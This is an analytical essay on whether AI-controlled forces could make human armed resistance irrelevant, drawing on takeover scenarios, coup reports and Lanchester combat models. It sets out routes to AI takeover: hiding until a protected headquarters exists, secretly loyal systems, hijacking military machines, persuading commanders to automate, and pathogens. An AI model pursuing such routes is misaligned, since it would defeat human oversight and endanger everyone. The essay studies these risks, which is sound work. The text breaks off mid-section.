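# Could AI-Controlled Forces Make Human Armed Resistance Irrelevant?

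## What it would mean for armed resistance to stop mattering

Armed resistance is the organised use of force, by regular armies or irregular fighters, against whoever holds power. Rulers have always needed other people to fight for them, maintain their weapons and make more, and those people could stop work or change sides. An artificial intelligence (AI) acting against human wishes would be in the same position for as long as it depended on people for that work. They could stop it by refusing, and if that failed, they could attack the machines it ran on. The question is what drones, ground robots (uncrewed land vehicles or legged machines) and cyber capabilities the AI would need before neither refusal nor attack could stop it.

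Armed resistance becomes irrelevant when no force that people could realistically organise would affect whether the AI gets what it uses force for. Resistance can win fights and still be irrelevant in this sense, as when guerrillas survive for years and destroy government patrols without stopping the government from governing. But a movement that looks weakened can also go on to win. The Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021) uses the Taliban leader Mohammed Omar to show how drones weaken a group they cannot destroy. He hid so completely, possibly for fear of drone strikes, that some of his own movement did not learn of his death for two years. The Taliban controlled Kabul three months after the report was published.

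### Killing without a decision, fighting without a workforce

Most public debate about military robots has been about lethal autonomy, a weapon's ability to select and attack a target without a human making the decision at that moment. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report, quoted in Reason's *Killer Robots* (2013), described weapons that could "select and engage targets without human intervention".

On 14 June 2013, a user called Epiphany posted *Near-Term Risk* on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The post followed a TED talk in which the thriller writer Daniel Suarez warned that autonomous weapons would let a few people concentrate a great deal of power. Epiphany added that a would-be tyrant has to persuade human soldiers to join a coup, and they may mutiny, whereas drones obey. The worry was about a human tyrant with a robot army, but much the same argument applies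 to an AI, since neither would depend on soldiers who could refuse orders.

A commenter objected that a robot army still needs people for logistics, maintenance and programming. To estimate how many, Epiphany assumed it would take as many programmers as Microsoft had employees (97,811) and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing had (171,700). That is 0.22% of the 120 million Americans fit for military service, or 0.44% after doubling for maintenance and supply, so about one in 200 would have to go along with the tyrant. Epiphany admitted that the estimate was crude. Another commenter argued that the comparison should be with the actual armed forces, which number a few million, so the share should be nearer 5%.

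The same commenter's more serious complaint was that the whole calculation rested on the wrong kind of autonomy. A weapon that fires itself only puts its operator out of range at the moment of killing. People still have to fuel, arm and launch it and send it towards the right enemy, and someone has to persuade them to do so. The commenter used "operational autonomy" for the more demanding property, a force's ability to plan, move, supply, arm and repair itself without human labour.

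Epiphany answered that whoever owned the first killer robots could use them to coerce the mechanics. A small coerced group could then run enough machines to coerce a larger one, and so on. The commenter replied that robots were not special in this respect, because using one base's drones to threaten another base's crews would start a civil war within the army, just as using rifles would. That seems right as long as the crews are large. The objection weakens as machines take over more of the crews' jobs, because ten people are easier to watch, bribe or frighten than a thousand.

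Even a force with full operational autonomy would eventually run out of working machines if it relied on a stock of spare parts, because machines break and get shot down. A self-sufficient force has operational autonomy and can also replace its losses without human labour or consent, which requires mines, chip plants, power stations and whatever connects them. Ajeya Cotra, who works on forecasting AI, uses "adequacy" for the stage at which machines can do a sector's work alone, if only barely. A self-sufficient force would need adequacy in many sectors at once. The definition includes consent because workers who don't know they are supplying an AI will do so without coercion, and can stop once they find out.

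### How many people a drone needs

To support the distinction, the commenter said that an F-16 fighter needed 100 support personnel, a Predator drone 168, and a Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, 180. Taking the pilot out of the aircraft had apparently increased the labour it needed. Others in the thread reasonably doubted this.

The three figures appear together in an article that Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote for *Foreign Policy* in early 2012, which Anderson (2012) quotes in *Readings*. Two of them appeared a couple of months earlier in the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), which credits the Air Force for the Predator figure. The Reaper's 180 seems to start with Zenko. The newspaper gives its two figures in different units. It takes about 168 people to keep one Predator aloft *for 24 hours*, while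 an F-16 needs fewer than 100 *per mission*. Zenko and the comment on LessWrong both left out these units.

One participant noticed this and put the F-16's endurance at three to four hours. Matching a Predator's 24 hours in the air would then take six to eight F-16 sorties, and the drone would need far fewer people per flight hour. This overcorrects somewhat, since the same mechanics can prepare an F-16 for more than one sortie a day. It is also unclear what "one Predator" means. The Air Force organises its drones into combat air patrols, which are round-the-clock flights over an area of operations, and the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that each patrol involves up to four aircraft. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Apples and Oranges* puts a Predator or Reaper patrol at about 170 people, which is so close to the older figure of 168 that the older figure was very likely also a count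 per patrol.

| Aircraft | People | Counted per | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | fewer than 100 | mission | Los Angeles Times |
| Predator | 168 | 24 hours aloft | Los Angeles Times |
| Reaper | 180 | no period given | Anderson, quoting Zenko |
| Predator or Reaper | about 170 | combat air patrol | Air & Space Forces Association |
| F-16 | 420 direct, 1,260 total | squadron of 12 | Congressional Budget Office |
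| Reaper | 380 direct, 1,020 total | squadron of 12 | Congressional Budget Office |

The last two rows come closest to a fair comparison. "Direct" personnel belong to the squadron itself, and the total adds support units and a share of overhead such as recruiting and basic training. The Reaper needs about a tenth fewer people in the squadron and a fifth fewer altogether. This contradicts the claim that drones take more people than fighters, at least per aircraft, but it also shows that most of the labour remains after the pilot is removed from the cockpit.

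Even this comparison is imperfect. The counts cover only military personnel, and in 2011 the Los Angeles Times judged that American drone operations could not continue without civilian contractors. The two aircraft also do different work. The Reaper is used to watch for long periods and carries a few weapons, with far less striking power than a fighter. The small drones flown in Ukraine are crewed very differently from either aircraft.

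The pattern extends beyond any one aircraft. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that major combat units contain only about a third of US military personnel. An armoured brigade has 4,040 soldiers of its own but accounts for 16,330 people including support and overhead. Machines that replaced every soldier in the brigade would still need the work of about 12,000 people.

### What the force would be for

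An AI might need force to survive shutdown, defeat armies, control a population, or destroy it. These aims require very different forces.

Surviving shutdown is the most modest goal. An AI runs on computers in buildings that need electricity and cooling, and people can cut the power or bomb the site. In Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), which imagines AI systems at war with humanity, the AIs therefore seek a protected "headquarters" early on. A small, mostly static force could be enough, since it would only have to hold a few sites or make attacking them dangerous enough that governments hesitate.

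Armies are harder opponents, but their uniforms, vehicles and bases make them visible. Defeating them takes concentrated firepower and enough replacement machines to outlast an enemy that is also replacing its losses. But the task ends when the enemy surrenders or breaks up.

Controlling a population has no such end. The force must be present day and night wherever people might act against it, so its strength is usually measured by force density, the number of security personnel, or machines doing their work, per 1,000 inhabitants. It must also distinguish fighters from civilians, and it cannot kill everyone it is unsure about if the economy is to keep running. More weapons do little to help identify fighters. The Congressional Budget Office observes that American strike forces are often limited more by information about targets than by the means to hit them.

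Destroying a population requires hardly any of this discrimination and no garrisons, and it may not require an army in the ordinary sense. But it also destroys the workforce, so an AI that still depended on people would cut off its own supplies.

An AI therefore faces a larger military problem if it depends on human labour, because it has to control the people whose work it uses and anyone who could interrupt them. An AI with a self-sufficient force can ignore people wherever they do not threaten it, and may need to protect only its computers, power supply and factories. Armed citizens make a country hard to occupy for an occupier who needs something from them, but they may be little obstacle to an AI that needs nothing.

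On the other hand, "computers, power and factories" could cover a lot of territory. If the factories depend on ore, machine tools and chips from several continents, AI-controlled forces would have to defend something like the industrial economy, with people living throughout it. How far this reassures us that armed resistance would still matter depends on how compact a self-sufficient industrial base could be.

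An AI could also get labour without force, by paying for it, deceiving the people who provide it, or holding authority that looks lawful over a state whose employees carry on as before. It would then need force only if the arrangement broke down, but at that point it would be in a weak position if its soldiers were human.

### The six jobs

The human work in a military force divides into six jobs: aiming, piloting, planning, servicing, supplying and authorising. An American air strike in Afghanistan in February 2010 shows how many people can share them. According to the Los Angeles Times, a contractor in Florida oversaw six enlisted analysts who spent hours watching a Predator's video of three vehicles. She sent written summaries to the drone's pilot in Nevada, who worked with a camera operator, an intelligence coordinator and a safety observer. He passed the information to an Army unit on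 the ground, whose captain ordered the strike. It killed at least 15 people, who turned out to be innocent. The newspaper's account does not mention the mechanics who fuelled and armed the aircraft.

Aiming covers finding a target, identifying it and putting the weapon on it. The analysts in Florida could not tell from the video what the men were carrying, and reported "possible weapons" and, at one point, children. A machine that takes over aiming has to resolve such uncertainty, or its makers have to accept the errors. Terminal guidance software takes over only the last part of aiming, steering a drone through the final stretch to a target a human has already chosen.

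Piloting means getting the machine to where it is needed. Software can do this easily enough in open sky with a good satellite signal. To replace the pilot in war, it must also work when an enemy jams the signal and cuts the radio link, and on the ground it must get past rubble, ditches and doors.

Planning means deciding what to attack, how to divide the machines between tasks, and what to do when the first plan fails. The LessWrong commenter thought planning was the real obstacle and guessed that computers wouldn't be able to run an army's strategy for at least twenty years, meaning 2033 or later.

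Servicing means refuelling, rearming, inspection and repair. People from more than 30 Air Force career fields operate or maintain the Predator and Reaper fleets, according to Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*. A robot mechanic would need to diagnose and fix unforeseen faults, with enough dexterity to work on equipment designed for human hands.

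Supplying a force requires moving fuel, ammunition, batteries and parts to where it is, and vehicles that can navigate on their own solve much of that problem. Those supplies must also be produced. A force that can operate without people has operational autonomy, but it is self-sufficient only if its supplies can also be produced without them.

Authorising force depends much more on permission than on skill. US law reserves the decision to use military force for the chain of command (or, in CIA strikes, for authorised civilian officials). A contractor may assess what is on the screen but may not make that decision. A machine takes over this job when people delegate the permission to it, or when it can forge the permission or act without it. That could happen in an afternoon, and long before robots can do physical work such as changing an engine.

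The number of people a machine replaces is a poor guide to how independent it has become. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, needed around 260 people per patrol, some 160 of them imagery analysts, according to the Air & Space Forces Association. Software that did all the analysts' work would cut the staff by more than half, but about a hundred people would remain, many of whom could keep the aircraft on the ground.

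### Against whom

The number of drones needed to make armed resistance irrelevant depends on who is resisting. The Reaper drone, for example, has been very useful against insurgents without air defences, but the Congressional Budget Office expects the same aircraft, with the same degree of autonomy, to be of limited use against an army with air defences.

The threshold at which armed resistance stops mattering depends on organisation as well as weaponry. An AI that had to fight for its data centres would face a much weaker opponent if officials spent six months arguing over whether anything was wrong, or if nobody had both the authority to cut the power and the knowledge of how to do it. It would face a stronger one if people had kept stocks of equipment that works without networks, and if soldiers still knew how to fight without software.

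People might also get help from other AI systems. In Suarez's fiction, citizens print weapons to match their government's. A commenter under *Near-Term Risk* hoped that drones built to hunt drones would favour the defender, but could not see why they should, because whatever works for those drones should also work for the drones built to hunt them, and the richest side wins on numbers. If people have AI systems as capable as the hostile one, and more factories, numbers could favour them. Karnofsky argues that this hope fails if the AI systems coordinate with each other against humans. Friendly machines raise the threshold only to the extent that people can rely on them, and an army whose soldiers had been replaced by machines that then turned against it would be worse off than one that had never bought them.

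## The arguments about whether an AI could do without human soldiers

No AI has fought a war on its own account, so the case that one could win rests on argument. Holden Karnofsky's version, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, depends mostly on how many AI systems there could be. He supposes that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate with each other, and he sets aside why they would want to. In his scenario, the systems are no smarter than people and have no bodies, but each can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer.

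Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing a transformative AI would need. He assumes about 10³⁰ operations to train the system and about 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware, and Karnofsky thinks there could quickly be billions of them.

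The estimate is rough, but the argument can still hold if it is far off. If each copy took ten times as much computing to run, as in Cotra's central estimate, there would still be 30 million copies, more than ten times the size of the US armed forces.

Because people can switch servers off, the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario mostly avoid causing trouble until they have a protected headquarters. To get one, they might recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, make a company's data centre appear to be doing its normal work, or strike a deal with a government. From there they earn money, buy more computers, build factories and arm themselves well enough to deter an attack. Finally they produce weapons in overwhelming numbers, take control of other people's weapons, or develop something like a bioweapon. People could still switch off any AI they caught helping the others, but would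 then struggle to get much use out of their own servers and robots and fall further behind.

In his view, keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger. Spare computing power would then be for rent everywhere, and a single escaped system could use it to copy itself, recruit a few people and grow while posing as a trading firm.

### From many minds to physical force

The comparison with the US armed forces makes the AIs look stronger than they would be, because soldiers can do physical work. Three hundred million AI copies working remotely could do a force's planning, watch its video, and fly its drones for as long as the radio link held. They might also forge an authorisation. But they would need robots or people to service the drones, refuel them and carry ammunition to them, and we can't infer from the number of copies how many of either they would have.

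Karnofsky recognises that the AIs would need a way to act physically, and much of his appendix is about how they would get one. He also argues that if a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, we would be right to worry. I think most readers would agree, but they would be worrying about theft, sabotage and manipulation. The attackers would still have to hire people on Earth to hold territory.

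Adding more minds also does not speed up work proportionally. AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, assumes this even for software. At one point, 300,000 copies of an AI do AI research at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million researchers. Progress speeds up only about fiftyfold because the copies must wait for computers to run their experiments. These are assumptions, but they come from people who think a rapid AI takeover is quite possible. Anyone building an arms factory also has to wait for concrete and machine tools.

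The argument from numbers therefore explains how AIs could become rich and hard to shut down much better than it explains how they could defeat an army. It becomes stronger if people have already put AI in charge of large numbers of drones and robots, because the AIs would then not have to find their own way to act physically. Karnofsky expects people to do this because it would be profitable, although he says his argument doesn't strictly depend on it.

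### Adequacy, parity, supremacy

Whether people would go that far is partly an economic question. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone for the end of the process: a set of AI systems and machines that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined three stages of automation by what would happen to a sector's output if someone removed the people or the machines.

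At present, removing the people from any major sector would cut its output by 100%. A sector reaches adequacy when that loss first falls below 100%, parity when removing the machines would cut output more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner can contribute nothing to a modern chess program except by deferring to it. The losses from removing the people and from removing the machines need not add up to 100%. A modern farm, for example, would lose well over 90% of its harvest without machines and all of it without people.

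The effect of a strike by all of an army's human soldiers, mechanics and suppliers depends on the stage. Before adequacy, the strike stops the army. At adequacy, it severely weakens the army, but some machines keep fighting. At supremacy, the army fights better without these people than it did with them.

Cotra focuses on two sectors, AI research and AI production, which covers chips, chip plants, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. She expects AI to reach supremacy in research first. The resulting systems would learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data, and would spread through mining, construction and chip-making. Supremacy in AI production would require machines with such a wide range of physical skills that people could contribute nothing to almost any physical goal whose success an outsider could judge, such as mining ore or blowing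 something up. By then, she writes, "every country on Earth is wholly reliant on its entirely-automated military", and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

She states the military claim in her closing lines without arguing for it. The claim doesn't follow from the definition of supremacy, which concerns what would happen if the people left, because an army is fully automated only if its government has let them leave. So the claim assumes that governments will choose the stronger force even where keeping soldiers would protect them against coups and malfunctions. It also assumes that they won't agree on limits with their rivals, and that even countries with no AI industry will buy automated armies from countries that have one.

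Cotra does take deployment seriously in Planned Obsolescence, where she notes that people might keep the physical work at power plants for themselves, in which case AI would not be self-sufficient however capable it was. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay automation of the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because that industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, but most armies are neither. Armies do have a stronger reason to automate than a business such as a farm, because keeping people on for sentimental reasons could lose them a war rather than just some profit. Her claim seems plausible for a few powerful states that are afraid of each other, but much less plausible for "every country on Earth".

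A government could also come to rely on AI forces well before they achieve supremacy. Once they reach parity with human soldiers, the government would lose more by switching off the machines than by sending the soldiers home. The soldiers could still do great damage by refusing to work, but the government would lose a great deal by taking their side.

### Three ways to get a force

An AI could acquire a force by receiving one from people, taking control of one that people believed they commanded, or building its own.

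Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is the fullest of these works on how a handover might go wrong. Like *Near-Term Risk*, it is about people who use machines to seize power, but most of its reasoning also fits an AI acting for itself. Robots would spare plotters the need to win over soldiers, whose loyalty to their institutions is the reason established democracies rarely see even an attempted coup. The report describes four military routes to a coup:

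- the army's machines obey one leader too readily
- the machines have a hidden loyalty to someone outside the chain of command
- an attacker hacks them
- someone builds a new force in secret

All except the secret build-up require the state to have deployed autonomous forces already.

A leader could get obedient machines without announcing any plan to misuse them. In one of the report's examples, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority.

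Hidden loyalty is closest to the case of an AI with its own aims. In Forethought's version, a company head tells the firm's AI workers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, until the army buys systems that have it. The army may test them carefully, but the loyalty may have been introduced long before it became a customer. The later steps could be the same if the AI workers acted for themselves instead of the company head.

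Forethought adds that an army need not be fully automated for this to be dangerous, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening. I doubt this precedent applies to an AI acting openly. A few battalions can take a capital when everyone else decides that resisting the new president isn't worth a civil war, but people might decide that resisting an AI is worth one. The precedent fits much better if the AI has a human figurehead.

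The report recommends that several officials share control of military AI, that armies use systems from several independent developers to build it, and that the machines refuse illegal orders. Letting a robot refuse orders on its own judgment is a good safeguard against an ambitious general, but it also gives more discretion to an AI whose judgment may be the problem.

Effective control can also pass to AI without anyone plotting to seize it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes companies and armies adopting AI through many small decisions, each of which saves time or money. People gradually lose the skills they would need to take the work back. A government that then removed AI from its armed forces would be outmatched by any rival that kept it, so it has to keep relying on automated defences.

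How permanent a military's dependence on AI would be depends on its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues call the wider economy's dependence on AI irreversible, but their military argument is about relative strength, so it would no longer hold if all the major powers gave up their automated systems together. They don't expect that to happen, since they regard a voluntary moratorium on AI development as impossible to verify. Even they, while warning about dependence, call AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential and suggest that human approval of every minor engagement may matter less than approval of severe or escalatory attacks. They also warn that approval can become a reflexive click.

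In the same work, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can deter each other from reckless AI projects because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage, either by cyberattack or by striking their data centres. If that is right, and if an automated army relied on similar data centres, people could still disable it by force. Doing so might leave their country defenceless, which is a reason to hesitate but would not prevent them from acting.

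*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which military control passes to AI without any AI seeking power. Governments replace soldiers with drones to save lives and money. Human operators command the drones at first, but nobody can direct tens of millions of them at once, so AI takes over almost all the control. Politicians then program automatic responses to border violations to show toughness. When the responses begin to trigger each other, stopping them is technically difficult and looks weak to voters. The machines keep fighting while the people they were supposed to protect die. Armed resistance is hardly relevant in this scenario because there is no ruler to resist.

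In the AI 2027 ending where the race continues, by contrast, an AI sets out to gain control of the army and succeeds. An American company's system, Agent-5, secretly serves the interests of the AI that designed it. In late 2027 it could plausibly attempt a coup, but it waits because people could probably still shut it down and still have more physical power, including nuclear weapons. In 2028 it persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying AI weapons, and promises them better ones within months. The commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. China's AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans production and people follow its instructions to build factories that make weapons and robots. By the end of 2029 everybody knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but confidence in them grows because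 they have behaved well. In 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

The AIs in AI 2027 never fight a battle against a human army. They get their forces with human permission and use them when hardly anyone is left to oppose them. AI 2027 puts humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, before the generals automate their forces. Within a few months, Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior officials, who would find losing access to it disabling. AI 2027 compares writing such a scenario to guessing the moves of a much better chess player, and does not insist on the details. The scenario shows how much this route to power depends on commanders' agreement, since Agent-5 had judged a coup without them too risky, but it is not evidence that real commanders would agree.

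Taking control of someone else's force would avoid the need for persuasion. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that an attacker could hack many military systems at once. If one developer's AI designed most of a country's autonomous weapons, the weapons would probably share software, and a few flaws might give an attacker access to most of them. The attacker could disable any machines it couldn't use. Forethought does not think that today's forces are autonomous or widespread enough for this to work. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider civilian machines, arguing that an AI that hacked humanoid robots in warehouses and homes would gain a physical foothold without building anything.

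An AI that stole a military's drones would still need them fueled, rearmed and repaired. If people did that work, they would presumably stop when the drones turned on them, and the AI would have only what was ready to use at that moment. That might be enough for a coup but probably not for a war. The AI would gain more from stealing an army that needed fewer people for maintenance and supply, so even this route depends heavily on how much of that work governments have already automated.

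Building a new force requires no help from the armed forces, but it takes longer. Forethought observes that nobody can raise a private army in secret today, because it would take too many people too long. If machines did both the design and the manufacturing, there would be few witnesses. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company has replaced its whole staff with machines and become an enormous robotic manufacturer. When the government, worried about monopoly power, moves to split it up, the chief executive has the robots build tiny drones to use against military and political leaders. Critch and Tsimerman imagine robotics companies whose machines can mine and manufacture everything needed to make more machines. In their scenario, nobody is sure how well these companies could defend themselves, and the political parties disagree over what to do about them.

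The factories in these examples are legal and operate openly. A government would have to act against them while they were still making ordinary products, and explain why to voters and shareholders.

### Supply chains, rival AIs and other weapons

Robots wear out, and replacing them takes an enormous amount of industry. Cotra's list of what an AI population would need to sustain itself and grow includes robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings, quartz from specialised mines, silicon wafers, and lithography machines to turn the wafers into chips. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon machines could do all this. A post called *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see a conventional robot industry growing and attack it before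 it was finished, and that while it was being built the AI would depend on an electricity supply and a few data centres.

The post itself answers that an AI could first take over one country through a human figurehead and build its industry there. But it estimates that this industry would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy. It says chip plants would be the main difficulty and hiding the industry could be hard. It suggests, without a calculation, that this growth might take around a year. The AI would also have to protect the factories well, because it would be most vulnerable to foreign attack while building them.

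A better reply is that an AI could win without being self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while people still did key physical tasks. Human dictators have long held power while depending on other people's work. But the AI would then need workers such as electricians, who could strike, sabotage the grid or join a rebellion. It would have to control a population, and people with weapons might still be able to deny it something it wanted. This reply therefore supports the claim that an AI could take power but undermines the claim that armed resistance would no longer matter.

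Another objection is that AIs may not act together, and some might fight on the human side. Karnofsky replies that friendly AIs are no help if the AIs are all working together against us, but this follows from his starting assumption that they coordinate.

AI 2027 describes how rival AIs might keep a deal. The American and Chinese AIs design a successor that serves a compromise between their aims, and it replaces them both step by step while each side watches the other. If one side broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran the new system, as well as all of its opponent's, so neither side needs to trust the other. But the plan requires a reliable way to build a superintelligence that does what its designers specified, which AI 2027 says is impossible today. AIs without such a method could still make and break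 looser bargains, as states do. An AI losing to a rival might also find human allies useful, since people would bring it power stations, factories and armies.

This objection therefore has some weight, particularly if armies follow Forethought's advice not to depend on a single developer. But people would be relying on an alliance of convenience, and an AI can defend them by force only if somebody gives it weapons. Governments will hand over more of their military power to machines the more seriously they take the idea of friendly AI defenders.

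Finally, an AI might not need much of an army. As Karnofsky mentions, it could recruit human allies who have their own soldiers, threaten leaders until they cooperated, or release a pathogen. Allies and threats would help it survive and gain influence, but would leave it dependent on people who might change their minds. Using a pathogen would avoid that dependence, and most of the scenarios in which humanity dies out include one. But a pathogen can only destroy a population, so it wouldn't help an AI that still needs workers.

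Hendrycks and colleagues describe a plan in which an AI uses hacked robots to spread a pathogen, then gradually rebuilds infrastructure over a period far longer than a human life. They do not explain how its computers would keep running in the meantime. Cotra argues that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would be "taking themselves down with us". By her reasoning, an AI could use a pathogen to avoid fighting most of humanity, but it would still need machines that could run a power grid immediately afterward.

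## How large a machine force would have to be

Military analysts decide how large a force needs to be for battle by comparing it with the enemy's, but for an occupation they use force density, the ratio of troops to inhabitants. An AI with enough machines to defeat every army might still have far too few to occupy their countries.

### Numbers and quality in battle

The best-known model of battle comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who proposed it around 1916. Combat models widely use his equations to calculate losses, as Fain (1977) noted in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*. Suppose two sides have A and B units, and every unit can see the enemy and fire at it. If one unit of side A destroys *a* enemy units per minute, and one unit of side B destroys *b*, then

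dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side that starts with the larger product wins if both fight to the end. This result is Lanchester's square law, which says that a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. The number of units is squared because a larger side fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 300 drones fight 100 identical ones, they destroy all 100 and lose only about 17. To match the 300, each of the 100 would have to be nine times as effective.

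Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the armed forces, applied this law to AI in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026) and concluded that AI favours quantity over quality. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, their example of a large advantage in quality was the Me 262, the German jet fighter of 1945. It was about nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51, but three times as many P-51s would have cancelled that advantage. The RAND team suspects that no side can gain much more than a nine-to-one advantage in quality over a sophisticated opponent.

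ScienceBlog gives the example of 300 superb autonomous fighters against 950 simpler ones, each a ninth as effective. Under the square law, the smaller fleet has a strength of 810,000 and the larger one 902,500. The larger fleet wins narrowly, and only about 300 of its 950 fighters survive.

AI lowers the price of the larger fleet. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, life support or trained pilot, and its owner can store it for years like a missile. The RAND team estimated that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 cheap aircraft cost about as much as 200 expensive ones, and the winning fleet is a third cheaper than the losing one. On equal budgets, the cheap fleet would win unless the expensive aircraft were more than 22 times as good (4.7 squared). The price gap would presumably be smaller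 if neither side's aircraft carried pilots, because the J-20's price includes what it takes to carry one.

The square law slightly favors the humans in a war between an AI and human armies. An AI's machines might react faster and cooperate better, but this only raises their effectiveness per unit, which matters less than numbers. If the AI's machines were three times as effective as the machines people controlled, people could match them with about 1.7 times as many. People would own nearly all the factories at the start of such a war, but the square law would favor the AI if it came to control most of the production.

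The law holds only where all units on both sides can fire at once. In a street or a tunnel, where only a few units from each side can meet at a time, the rest of the larger force cannot fire, so a side outnumbered three to one needs units only about three times as good to match it. In the model, both sides also fight to the last unit. Human soldiers usually retreat or surrender long before that, and machines need not, so machines would probably have the advantage over a human force of equal calculated strength.

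It also assumes that a commander can direct the whole force. The RAND team considered whether AI would centralize command in one very capable machine general or push decisions down to individual swarms. According to ScienceBlog, the team expects neither, because front-line units and headquarters each have information the other lacks. Copies of one AI might trust each other more than human officers do, but they would still have to act on incomplete information when an enemy jammed their radios.

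The machines in a large force may also share a software flaw that could stop them all at once, which the square law doesn't account for. At present, attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect all of the software. The RAND team thinks AI could reduce this advantage by writing code with fewer flaws, although the AI systems guarding a network would themselves become targets.

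### Fighters who hide

Irregular fighters avoid the kind of battle Lanchester had in mind. Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, adapted the equations to show how guerrillas can defeat a regular force with more people and better weapons. His guerrillas, G, shoot from hiding at regular soldiers, R, whom they can see. The regulars can only fire back into the area where they think the guerrillas are:

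dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rRG.

The regulars' losses depend on the number of guerrillas and on *g*, how effective each one is. The guerrillas' losses depend on the number of regulars, on *r*, and on G itself, because blind fire hits more people when there are more people in the area to hit. The value of *r* is small when the hiding place is large compared with the area that one regular's fire covers. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that the two sides run out together when

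rR²/2 = gG.

If 100 guerrillas ambush a column, and each is at first 100 times as likely to hit someone as a soldier firing blindly, the column needs about 1,400 soldiers to match them, or 14 for every guerrilla. If 400 guerrillas hid in the same area, the column would need only twice as many soldiers, or seven for every guerrilla, so hiding helps small groups most.

Now suppose surveillance reveals every guerrilla. The regulars can aim, and each of them destroys guerrillas at a steady rate ρ however few are left. The second equation becomes dG/dt = −ρR, which is Lanchester's, and the sides are even when ρR² = gG². If both sides shoot equally well, 100 regulars are now a match for 100 guerrillas, where 1,400 were needed before. No plausible improvement in the regulars' rifles would reduce the number needed by as much. An AI could therefore manage with a much smaller force if it could find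 hidden fighters, but would gain little from better weapons if it couldn't.

These calculations describe a single fight. Deitchman thought regulars could win by choosing the right weapons, tactics and group sizes, but would find it hard to reduce the large overall force ratios they needed. Schaffer (1968), who extended the approach to include supporting weapons and morale, cautioned that such models cannot predict how an insurgency will end.

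According to the RAND study, AI probably won't make the battlefield transparent, because it can also help people hide. The study describes hypothetical "fog of war machines" that would direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops while satellites are out of view. ScienceBlog adds a mathematical reason, which is that combining reports from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every large case. I would not put much weight on that, since a hunter rarely needs the perfect answer and rough methods often work well on hard problems. A better argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have.

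Guerrillas have always been able to hide among civilians, who look just like them. A camera can show that a man is carrying something, but not what he means to do with it. If nine out of ten people a machine fires at are not fighters, it is a tenth as effective as it would be if it fired only at fighters. By Lanchester's square law, the force would then have to be about three times as large to make up the difference.

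Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard*, modelled how mistaken strikes affect a government's war against a small group of insurgents scattered through a population. When the government's intelligence is poor, its strikes hit bystanders instead of insurgents, and some of the survivors join the insurgency. If 90 strikes out of 100 each kill a fighter and the other ten each kill a bystander, the insurgency still grows if every bystander's death brings in more than nine recruits. The last few fighters are also the hardest to find. Kress and Szechtman found that, even under assumptions that favour the government, force could not eliminate the insurgency and could at best contain it at a fixed level.

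An AI might only want to contain the resistance, which could survive and still be irrelevant. The result also depends on people responding to killings by joining the resistance. An AI that didn't need the population might not care whether bystanders hated it, but it would still have to deal with the recruits.

### Counting by population

James Quinlivan of RAND argued in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) that the size of an occupying force should be proportional to the population and has little to do with the number of insurgents, because the force has to protect inhabitants from insurgents and cut insurgents off from people who might feed or hide them.

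Quinlivan collected examples and sorted them by force density:

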